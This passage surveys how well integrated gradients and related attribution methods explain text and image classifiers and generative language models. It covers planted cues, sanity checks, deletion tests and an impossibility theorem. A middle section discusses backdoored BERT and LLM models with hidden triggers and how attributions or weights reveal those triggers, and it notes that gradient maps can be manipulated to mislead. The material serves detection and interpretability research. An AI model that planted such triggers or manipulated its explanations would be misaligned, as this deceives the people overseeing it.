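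An invented token that always determines the label is easy to find. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a subtler cue in film reviews. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. The classifier was GPT-2, an early generative model. When 0.3 percent of the training reviews contained these names, putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy from 84 to 54 percent.

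The researchers then scored 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the planted actor and once with a random name. A good method should give the planted name a consistently larger score, ignoring the sign. IG separated the planted name from the random names less well than both LIME and the researchers' own method, which traces the output of a few attention heads back to the tokens. The comparison with LIME is more informative, because the researchers designed their own method after studying how these classifiers process the planted names. Their description of IG does not include the baseline, so a poor baseline may explain part of the gap.

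They also counted how many words from a list of emotionally loaded words reached the top five scores in reviews without planted names. LIME found 29 and IG found 16. This count is weaker evidence, because a classifier doesn't necessarily rely on the words that people find emotional.

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built a dataset where the words that determine the label are known, without inventing tokens. They rewrote 1,610 sentences in male, female and non-binary versions, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Aunt", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the altered words carry information about the label, so a high score for "heart" counts as an error.

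That error could come from the attribution method or from the model. BERT may have learned in pretraining to associate "heart" with women, and a faithful map would then show that association. The benchmark measures whether scores find the words that predict the label in the data, which can differ from the words a particular model uses.

Wilming and colleagues fine-tuned different sets of layers while keeping classification accuracy equivalent. The scores matched the known answers better when more layers had been fine-tuned, and tuning or retraining the embeddings particularly helped. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can therefore get maps of different quality because they were fine-tuned differently. If a reference model has frozen embeddings and the updated model doesn't, a change in their maps may come from that difference rather than from the new training data.

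### Testing a score difference

Bastings and colleagues measured whether planted tokens rank highest within one model. Their protocol also produces a second model that has not learned the rule, so the same experiment can test score differences between models. A researcher would score the same planted texts with both models, subtract the second model's scores from the first's, and check whether the planted tokens have the largest increases.

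A method can pass the one-model test and fail this one. Consider these invented scores:

| Token | Model that learned the rule | Model trained on original data | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| #1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| lovely | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The planted token ranks first in the model whose predictions depend on it, but "lovely" has the larger difference in score between the two models. This would be because #1 also scores high in the model where it should be irrelevant.

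The two-model test should use ordinary words as planted tokens and freeze the embeddings in both models, which would make the difference in scores easier to interpret. Training on the original data never adjusts the embedding of an invented token, so the second model would be reacting to an arbitrary vector. Bastings and colleagues mention that ordinary words can serve as planted tokens if the dataset contains no counterexamples to the rule.

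Backdoored models come close to this design. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) compares hundreds of clean and backdoored sentiment classifiers, including 450 of each for IMDB. The triggers were characters, neutral words such as "entirely", or short phrases. On ordinary reviews, the backdoored IMDB classifiers were almost as accurate as the clean ones (90.3 versus 91.0 percent), but a trigger made the backdoored ones give the wrong label 97 percent of the time.

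In reviews containing the trigger, the trigger's average attribution was 0.14 in backdoored IMDB models and 0.01 in clean ones. For Amazon reviews, the averages were 0.27 and 0.02. These figures come from attention heads that normally focus on meaningful words but shift to the trigger when it appears. The scores clearly separate the two groups of models, using words that both groups have seen. However, the study applied IG to attention weights instead of embeddings, and selecting heads that shift towards the trigger makes a large gap more likely. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses scores that combine attention with gradients and also finds that a trigger stands out from ordinary words in SST2 sentences.

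*Reasoning Stabilization Point* trained two small transformers on data in which 80 percent of the examples contained a planted token that matched the label. The token's share of the total absolute gradient-times-input score peaked around the third of five passes over the data. Accuracy on clean validation texts remained fairly high, although DistilBERT's best result on a question-answering dataset was 84.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without the planted token. The paper does not report how often the models followed the token when it contradicted the text, so we know less about how much they relied on it than we do for the models studied by Bastings and colleagues.

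A large score change also has to be unusual for that token. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had changed a model's response to it, calculated from the weights alone. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw score had nothing to do with a backdoor. The method found triggers only after Khilar converted each score to

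(score in the suspect model − average score in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

The same conversion could be used with IG. If the score of "slow" rises by 1.6 in classifier B, but also by 1.2 to 1.8 in several classifiers fine-tuned on unrelated reviews, the festival reviews are probably not the cause.

Finding the trigger doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models with one and eight billion parameters, in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

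### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which word to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether maps help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on a cue if adding it moved more than 85 percent of other images into that class, and as clean if every cue moved fewer than 10 percent.

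They then measured the visual similarity of the maps on a scale where 1 means identical. For IG and the text tag, the results were:

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tagged images: shortcut model and a map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Tagged images: clean model and a map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Tagged images: clean model and shortcut model | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
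| Untagged images: clean model and shortcut model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

For the dog photographs, the clean model's map resembles a map of the tag almost as closely as the shortcut model's map does. This is the same kind of false alarm as in the invented scores for #1, and it would make a real difference between the models hard to see. One possible cause is that every IG score is multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline, and a bright tag is far from the baseline.

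In the last row, the two models' maps differ even without the tag. This seems more encouraging, but the number means little unless we know how much the maps of two clean models differ. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, used an artificial example to show how uninformative this measure can be. Maps that perfectly distinguished clean from shortcut-trained models wherever the cue was relevant had a similarity of 0.991, and maps of pure noise had 0.996.

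Cardozo and colleagues used many models instead of one pair. For each cue, they trained 100 clean and 100 shortcut-trained classifiers on simple images of shapes. They trained another network to tell whether a heatmap came from a clean or a shortcut-trained classifier, and tested it on 60 classifiers it had not seen. This network was right 80 percent of the time for a small square, 83 percent for a stripe and 72 percent for noise, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to between 59 and 69 percent on images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class linked to it.

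The heatmaps therefore contain information about the shortcut, often in a form people can't see. But the network learned from 70 classifiers with the same planted cue, and an analyst who doesn't suspect a cue can't produce such examples. For text classifiers, comparing several runs of each model is more practical.

People judged the model poorly from the maps alone. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The shortcut-trained model got a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts, and 4 with no explanation. The study did not give participants IG maps, but IG and SmoothGrad had similar results in the similarity tests.

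Adebayo and colleagues advise analysts to use inputs that contain the suspected cue and to score the class it is linked to. This matters even more for text, because an absent word can't receive a token score. If classifier B learned that "festival" means "positive", maps for reviews without that word won't show this directly. An analyst could search the new training data for words that are unusually common under one label, insert them into ordinary reviews, and compare both models' scores and predictions.

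Some cues have no specific location in the input for scores to highlight. All the methods struggled to reveal reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) similarly reports that a language model's IG scores were concentrated on a planted trigger word, but no single word dominated when the hidden rule did not depend on particular words. A classifier could learn that long reviews are positive, and its token scores might spread that effect over dozens of harmless words. Shortening or lengthening reviews without changing the opinion they express would test for that rule more directly.

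## What do the scores fail to say about a model's behaviour?

Planted cues test whether a method ranks the right words first. People also use scores to predict how a model's output would change if its input changed, for example whether stronger praise would raise a classifier's output. Even an exact IG score may not help predict this, as a model with a single input can show.

When a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to be F(x) − F(x′), because it alone must account for the whole change in output. For example, suppose three models are each scored at an input of 1 against a baseline of 0. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, the second's rises to 2 at x = 2/3 and then falls back to 1, and the third's falls steadily from 4 to 1.

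| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | IG score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 2, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Falls steadily | 4 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The top two models have the same score, but if each output continues in the same direction as the input passes 1, a small increase in the input raises one output and lowers the other. The bottom two models give the same output for every input between 2/3 and 1, yet their scores are 1 and −3. In all three rows, the score correctly gives the effect of moving the input from 0 to 1, but it should not be used to predict the effect of a small change near 1.

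### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extends this example to models with many inputs. In its setup, a user sees the scores for an input x and wants to know how the model responds when one feature changes by at most δ. The user has two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". A test is any rule that converts the scores into a probability of rejecting the "rises" hypothesis.

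Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability that it keeps "rises" when the output does rise, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects "rises" when the output falls. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the description. A coin flip gets 1/2 for each, and always rejecting gets 0 and 1, so guessing gives a total of 1. The theorem proves that with a complete and linear attribution method, no rule can do better:

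specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A scoring method is linear here if, when a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature's score depends only on the function that uses it. IG and SHAP are both complete and linear in this narrow sense.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption because they can reproduce any function made of straight-line pieces.

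The proof constructs two models that respond only to the feature in question. Inside the range, the first model's output rises with the feature and the second's falls. Outside the range, each model's output changes so that it equals F(x) − s at the baseline, for the same chosen score s. In both models, the feature therefore scores s and every other feature scores zero. Because the scores are identical, the user's rule must reject "rises" with the same probability p for both models. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

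This theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores, and IG satisfies both of the properties in it. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once.

The same limit applies to score differences. When two models share embeddings and settings, the difference between their scores is the IG score of the function D, model B's output minus model A's. D can be nonlinear between the baseline and the text, just as a single model can. Even if "lovely" has a positive score difference, a slight change to its embedding could raise or lower model B's output relative to model A's.

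### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about worst cases. Training may rarely produce models whose outputs bend where the proof requires, and if a user can show this for a particular class of models, the result does not apply to that class. In a linear model, for instance, scores do show how the output responds. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient can detect whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change, while IG can do no better than guessing. Finally, the theorem does not cover changes that reach the baseline, which are the changes that completeness describes.

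Text doesn't fit the proof's assumptions exactly, because a user replaces whole words instead of slightly adjusting an embedding. However, Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete features with more than a few possible values. A film reviewer has many words to choose from, so their result probably applies to film reviews too.

They also tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They asked whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Each feature varied by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. IG and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test was harsh because each feature was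 a single pixel, and 20 integration steps may have been too few for IG. These results show that the problem occurs in ordinary trained networks, but they don't measure how often it occurs for words.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. If an output can change by at most L per unit of a feature, an effect of size ε can't hide in an arbitrarily narrow part of the range. For one feature, the probability that n random queries detect the effect is

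1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect it 92 percent of the time, and the test never gives a false positive. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting it more than 90 percent of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries.

Answering a question about a specific edit takes much less computation. To find out whether replacing "slow" with "long" affects classifier B more than classifier A, we need four runs, one for each model on each version of the review.

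### Do the maps depend on what the model learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the much weaker requirement that a map should change when someone destroys what the model has learned. In one check, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

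The results for IG depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. In Inception-v3, the outline of a bird remained visible in the IG map after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But the correlation between signed rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When a model was trained on shuffled labels, many signs in the IG maps for images of digits also changed, while the shape of the digit remained.

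Every IG score includes the factor x − x′, which does not depend on the model. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero in any network, while a bright pixel can get a large score of either sign. A map of absolute scores can therefore resemble the image even when the gradients are noise. Someone who only looks at the map may mistake this resemblance for evidence about the model.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the checks on a BERT film-review classifier in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They added up each token's IG scores across its embedding dimensions. When they randomised only the classification layer, the median cosine similarity between the new and original maps was close to zero. They suggest that embeddings lack the strong visual patterns of images, and that positive and negative products tend to cancel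 in the sum. Taking a norm instead of a sum prevents this cancellation, which may be partly why Zafar and colleagues found considerable overlap with an untrained model.

A median similarity near zero is less conclusive than it seems for a two-class classifier. A random final layer can reverse the output's direction, which flips the sign of every score but keeps the same words prominent. Some random layers would then give similarities near 1 and others near −1, with a median near zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues did find that rank correlations varied more for text than for images. Comparing absolute scores as well would show whether the same words remain prominent.

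### Criticism of the randomization checks

Maps from a trained and an untrained network may look similar because both networks respond to the same part of the input. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so both networks may respond to it. They built tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Maps from the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps from an untrained one highlighted both objects.

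The experiments tested plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, but did not test IG. Guided backpropagation had failed the original checks but passed the ones in these experiments. A comparable test for text could join two reviews and train a classifier to label only one of them. A review as short as "lovely film" has too few words for similarity between maps to mean much.

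Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify two further problems. Random noise scores very well on the check, because a good result requires dissimilar maps and two unrelated noise maps are highly dissimilar. The check therefore can't rank methods, since a noisy method will look more sensitive to the model than a stable one.

Randomising the top layers also leaves part of the model intact. If a feature has no effect on the output of the lower layers, it can't affect any network built on top of them, so a faithful method should give it a score of zero both before and after randomisation. Residual connections preserve even more of the model. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of an image network with these connections, its logits still correlated with the original ones. BERT also has residual connections, so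 some similarity between its maps before and after randomisation may be correct.

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than IG when they hid parts of images and compared the effects on the output with the scores. But they don't dispute that scores should depend on the model, and they cite later work in which IG passed the check for this once the comparison kept the signs of its scores.

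Passing the checks would not establish that a score difference between classifiers A and B is meaningful. The checks compare a trained model with a deliberately damaged one, and two fine-tuned versions of BERT differ from each other far less than those two models do.

### Shifting the input without changing the predictions

Kindermans and colleagues tested the reverse requirement with their two encodings of handwritten digits. They call it input invariance: if a change to the input has no effect on the model's predictions, it should have no effect on the map either. Their second network cancels a shift m in the input by adjusting the bias b of each first-layer neuron with weights w:

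w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

Plain gradients pass the test because the slopes don't change. Whether IG passes depends on the baseline. Two networks with one-pixel inputs show this. The first is F(x) = x, with black at 0 and white at 1. The second is F(x) = x + 1, with black at −1 and white at 0.

| IG score | First network | Second network |
|---|---:|---:|
| White pixel, zero baseline | 1 | 0 |
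| Black pixel, zero baseline | 0 | −1 |
| White pixel, black baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Black pixel, black baseline | 0 | 0 |

All the scores in the table are exact, but the two networks get the same scores only with the black baseline. This solution failed under the checkerboard shift because Kindermans and colleagues kept a uniform image as the baseline. The shift turns a black image into a checkerboard, so no uniform image can represent black in the shifted encoding.

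Such a mismatch is easy to see in images, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that it is harder to detect in text and audio, where a person can't inspect the baseline by eye. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) shows that someone can also deliberately alter a text model so that its gradient maps mislead while its predictions stay nearly the same. IG was the most resilient of the three map methods tested.

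### Testing scores by deleting words

When researchers don't know which words matter, they often judge a map by removing words and observing the prediction. Three measures are common:

- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the words with the highest scores. Higher values are better.
- Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words. Lower values are better.
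- Log-odds, which Enguehard reports alongside the other two, is the logarithm of the class's probability after removing the top words, minus its logarithm before. Lower values are better.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. Without "lovely" the probability is 0.60, and with only "lovely" it is 0.90. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35, sufficiency is 0.05 and log-odds is log(0.60/0.95), or −0.46.

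These definitions don't specify what should replace a removed word. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of single words. If a tester replaces the word with a mask, every test input becomes the same mask token. This input never appeared during fine-tuning, so the model's response to it depends largely on the starting weights and other chance factors in training. The measured importance of every word then depends on that arbitrary response. Two fine-tuned copies could get different results for "lovely" only because they respond differently to the mask.

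Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words, using ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models for each of two datasets. They removed random words and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the remaining text was less unusual to the model. The two best methods were replacing words with mask tokens and using an attention mask to hide them from the model. On SST2, BERT lost up to 10.45 points more accuracy with zero vectors than with mask tokens. RoBERTa lost up to 4.72 points more when words were cut out and the gap was closed than with the attention mask.

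Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts. They added a second copy of each training example with most of its words hidden and the label unchanged. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. This extra training also changed the results of the deletion test. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points for ordinary BERT models and for models with the extra training:

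| Dataset | IG, ordinary | IG, extra training | LIME, ordinary | LIME, extra training | Random search, ordinary | Random search, extra training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SNLI | 34.0 | 43.2 | 82.2 | 75.3 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | 16.8 | 12.2 | 52.0 | 36.3 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 26.5 | 20.9 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 17.8 | 13.7 | 33.9 | 22.1 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
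| MultiRC | 15.5 | 11.8 | 39.8 | 28.6 | 35.3 | 22.2 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, random search beats LIME for the ordinary models but loses to it after the extra training. Someone comparing two classifiers, A and B, could similarly misread a difference in comprehensiveness. If B's comprehensiveness is lower, its token scores may be less faithful, or B may cope better with missing words.

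IG has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on every dataset, with or without the extra training, though the comparison somewhat favoured the other two. Random search tried up to about 1,000 sets of words and kept the one with the highest comprehensiveness. LIME hid words with the same attention mask as the test, while IG used mask tokens as its baseline. Still, the gaps are large enough to show that a user who wants the set of words whose removal matters most would do better to search for it directly.

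### When the test uses the same substitute as the method

The two-token linear model used earlier to compare baselines also shows how a deletion test can favour one of them. IG gave its tokens scores of 3 and 6 with a baseline of zero vectors, but 1 and 0 when the baseline vector was (0, 2). Now suppose that a tester removes one token at a time:

| Substitute for the removed token | Fall in output without token 1 | Fall in output without token 2 |
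|---|---:|---:|
| Zero vector | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0 |

Each row exactly reproduces the IG scores for the matching baseline. Testers will therefore conclude that the baseline they delete with, whether zeros or (0, 2), is right and that the other ranks the tokens backwards.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves a general version for linear models. If the tester sets removed features to zero, IG with a zero baseline gives the best possible ranking, as do gradient times input and methods that hide features. If the tester adds noise to the features instead, ranking them by their plain gradients is best. A transformer is not linear, so matching the substitute to the baseline doesn't guarantee the best ranking, but it can still bias the result. This is a reason for caution about mask baselines, which did best when Enguehard replaced words with masks and worst when Aghababaei and colleagues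 removed words differently.

Methods that score words by hiding them have a similar advantage on deletion tests. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method that scores features by zeroing them should, in theory, set the upper limit on a deletion test that measures the change in probability. The paper instead counts changes in the predicted class, which may weaken this advantage. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which tests six language models, recommends comparing deletion results only when the words were removed in the same way.

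*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove words only partly by setting random entries of each token's embedding to zero. For comprehensiveness, the higher a token's score, the more of its entries are set to zero. But an embedding with half its entries set to zero is also unlike anything in ordinary text. Masks are less of a problem for the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, because its training often replaced tokens with masks.

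When comparing two classifiers, it is safest to use the same substitute words for both. Replacing "slow" with an ordinary word such as "long" keeps the review readable, but the result is then an effect relative to "long", so it helps to repeat the test with several replacements.

### When attribution methods disagree

Explanation methods often rank the same words differently for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5.

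In a small comparison, Kancharla (2026), *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, applied three explanation methods to one DistilBERT film-review classifier. IG highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, often favoured punctuation and the special token at the start of the input. SHAP found some sentiment words, but its scores were noisy and changed with the settings. Kancharla concludes that IG was the most reliable of the three, partly because its maps matched human intuition. That match is evidence that the maps are plausible, but it doesn't establish that the classifier used the highlighted words.

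Two methods can disagree and both be correct. In the earlier model where either "lovely" or "superb" is enough for an output of 1, IG gives each word 1/2, but deleting either word alone doesn't change the output. A user who wants to know whether removing "lovely" will change the output should use the deletion result, even if IG's map looks more sensible.

Methods can also agree because they share an error, so agreement does not prove that their scores are correct. In the planted-word tests on BERT, gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline had the same precision in every setting, and both often missed the word that decided the label. If both showed that "slow" had gained importance in an updated model, the second result would add little to the first. LIME would be a more useful check because it hides words instead of using gradients. If its scores disagreed with IG's, the user could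 replace "slow" in a sample of reviews and compare how much each model's output changed.

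## Does the method work on large generative language models?

Most of the tests so far used classifiers, which give each text a single label. A generative model writes its answer one token at a time, so every token of the answer has its own target and map. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which answers "What is the capital of Vietnam?" with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." Its tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi". When the model predicts "anoi", its input already includes "H", so most of the credit in the map for "anoi" may go to "H", a token the model itself wrote.

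### One score per prompt token

A user who wants to know how the prompt affected the whole answer has to combine these maps. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Log-probabilities therefore add up:

log P(Y | X) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | X, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Here X is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer Y. Suppose the IG path moves the prompt from a baseline X′ to X but leaves the answer's tokens in place. Completeness then holds for each map separately, and adding the maps gives every prompt token one score. These scores add up to

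log P(Y | X) − log P(Y | X′)

With this method, "Vietnam" still gets credit for "Hanoi". Its score may be low in the map for "anoi", because "H" already makes "anoi" likely, but it can be high in the map for "H". If the baseline also replaces "H", part of the total goes to that token, and a display that shows only the prompt will omit that part.

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes software for this calculation. The user supplies an answer or lets the model write one. For a supplied answer, the target is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Captum's tutorial on language models shows that the software returns one score per prompt token for the whole answer, and a table with a separate row for each token of the answer.

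The table is worth keeping because scores for different parts of an answer can cancel when added together. Miglani, Yang and colleagues examined why a model would list golf, hiking and cooking as the interests of a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. Using Shapley values instead of IG, they found that "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to −0.07, so from the total alone, the city would seem to have hardly mattered.

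When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a prompt word can affect the response directly or through the reasoning. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) treats each sentence of the final response as a separate target and scores the earlier reasoning along with any text the user provided. If the reasoning stays fixed, a prompt word gets credit only for its direct effect on the response, so a word that influenced the response through the reasoning could score close to zero. Its influence would appear only in the attribution maps for the reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens.

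### A fixed answer or each model's own

When two models write different answers, the user can score one fixed answer under both models or score each model's own answer. With a fixed answer, shared embeddings and identical settings, the score differences are the IG scores of

log P_B(Y | X) − log P_A(Y | X)

and add up as linearity and completeness require. Scoring each model's own answer shows which words supported what it actually wrote. Subtracting those scores, however, has the same flaw as comparing two classifiers' predicted classes, because the targets differ.

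A fixed answer can also put one of the models in an unusual position. Suppose someone asks whether to see a film, and model A writes "Yes, go". The two models might give its tokens these invented log-probabilities:

| Token | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes | −0.1 | −4.0 | −3.9 |
| , | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| go | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Model B would begin with "Yes" only about 2 percent of the time. After "Yes", B continues much as A does, but the maps for its later tokens apply to a situation B would rarely reach on its own. Almost all the disagreement is at the first token, so that token's map is the one to compare.

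A third option is to apply a single target that compares both answers, such as log P("Yes, go") − log P("No, skip it"), to both models. Influences that raise both log-probabilities by the same amount then cancel, for example words in the prompt that call for a reply in English. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses a target of this kind to find the tokens that favour a preferred answer over a dispreferred one. The two answers should have similar wording and length, since a longer answer adds more log-probabilities to the sum and an odd phrase can dominate it.

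### What can stand for an empty prompt?

BERT at least has a mask token, but most generative models are autoregressive. They learn to predict the next token from intact text, and this training doesn't teach them to recognise a missing word.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this a requirement called validity. A test that alters the input is valid only if the model's training included inputs altered in the same way. For ordinary models, zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks all fail this requirement, so the output may change because the model is extrapolating, regardless of what the removed word contributed. Padding fails by the same reasoning, because training normally hides it from the model. Padding also may not have its own token. Captum's tutorial sets Llama 2's padding token to the end-of-sequence token, so a padding baseline would be a row of end-of-sequence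 tokens.

A baseline of zero vectors can seem more neutral than it is. In a transformer without bias terms or learned shifts, such as Llama, an all-zero input stays at zero through every layer. Every next token then gets the same logit, so the difference between any two logits is exactly zero. The baseline satisfies the near-zero rule perfectly, but only because the input gives the model no information.

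The paper's own solution is to train a different kind of model. Steerling-8B, built by the company Guide Labs, is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. During training, mask tokens replace a random share of the tokens in each text, from none to all, and the model learns to restore the originals. The model has therefore been trained on masked words, including texts made entirely of masks. The tokenizer has a separate padding token, so the mask token doesn't also have to mark unused space.

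Steerling's scores for input tokens don't come from IG. The score of token i is the fall in the target logit when a mask replaces it:

αᵢ = logit(x) − logit(x with token i masked)

Like other scores computed by removing one word at a time, these can miss words that duplicate each other. Applying IG to Steerling with its learned mask as the baseline would share the credit between such words. Training would have covered both ends of the path, but not the points in between, which are mixtures of a mask and a word.

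It also can't help with a model already trained another way. Guide Labs reports that Steerling comes within roughly 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Developers could therefore choose this design for a new model and keep most of its ability.

### The first tokens and the start of the path

The most direct negative evidence comes from *Jacobian Scopes*, which examined Llama-3.2 1B's prediction that a person was "liberal". The norm of a single gradient at the real input highlighted the word "Columbia" in the prompt. IG with a zero baseline instead gave much of the weight to the first few tokens and obscured "Columbia".

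To find the cause, the researchers plotted the size of each token's gradient at several points along the path. About 1 percent of the way along, the gradients were large and shrank roughly exponentially with distance from the start of the text. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The researchers attribute the first pattern to attention sinks, which are early tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Normalisation probably also enlarges the gradients near the start of the path, because the slope through the first normalisation can be up to 100 times as steep when an embedding is scaled down to 1 percent of its size.

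This is one sentence, and the case against IG's map rests partly on "Columbia" being the word a person would choose. The paper's larger test doesn't depend on human judgement. It covers six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA) and the last word of an English translation from German (IWSLT2017), with 1,000 passages for each task. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the correct word's log-probability. These are the average falls, where higher is better:

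| Model | Story, random | Story, gradient × input | Story, IG | Translation, random | Translation, gradient × input | Translation, IG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.26 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
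| Gemma-3 1B | 0.42 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 0.18 | 1.17 | 1.34 |

IG beats a random order in every setting, so the paper's phrase "performs poorly" is too strong as a general description. But IG is clearly better than gradient times input in only one of the twelve settings, translation with Gemma-3 4B, where it also beats all three of the paper's own methods. On the Qwen models, IG and gradient times input score almost the same, so the extra gradients along the path brought no benefit there.

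The results also depend on how the researchers removed the tokens. When they used padding tokens instead of zero vectors, IG's large deficit on Gemma-3 1B disappeared, and so did its lead on Gemma-3 4B. Its deficit on Llama remained, and it grew for the smaller model. With Llama-3.2 3B, for example, IG scored 0.77 on the story passages, compared with 1.32 for gradient times input. The evidence against this version of IG is therefore most consistent for the Llama family.

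That version used a zero baseline, 20 steps and an L2 norm for each token. Its first step was at α = 0.05, so the benchmark did not include the part of the path where distortion was strongest in the single example. A test of signed sums, other baselines or a more accurate integral could give different results.

### A case where IG worked well

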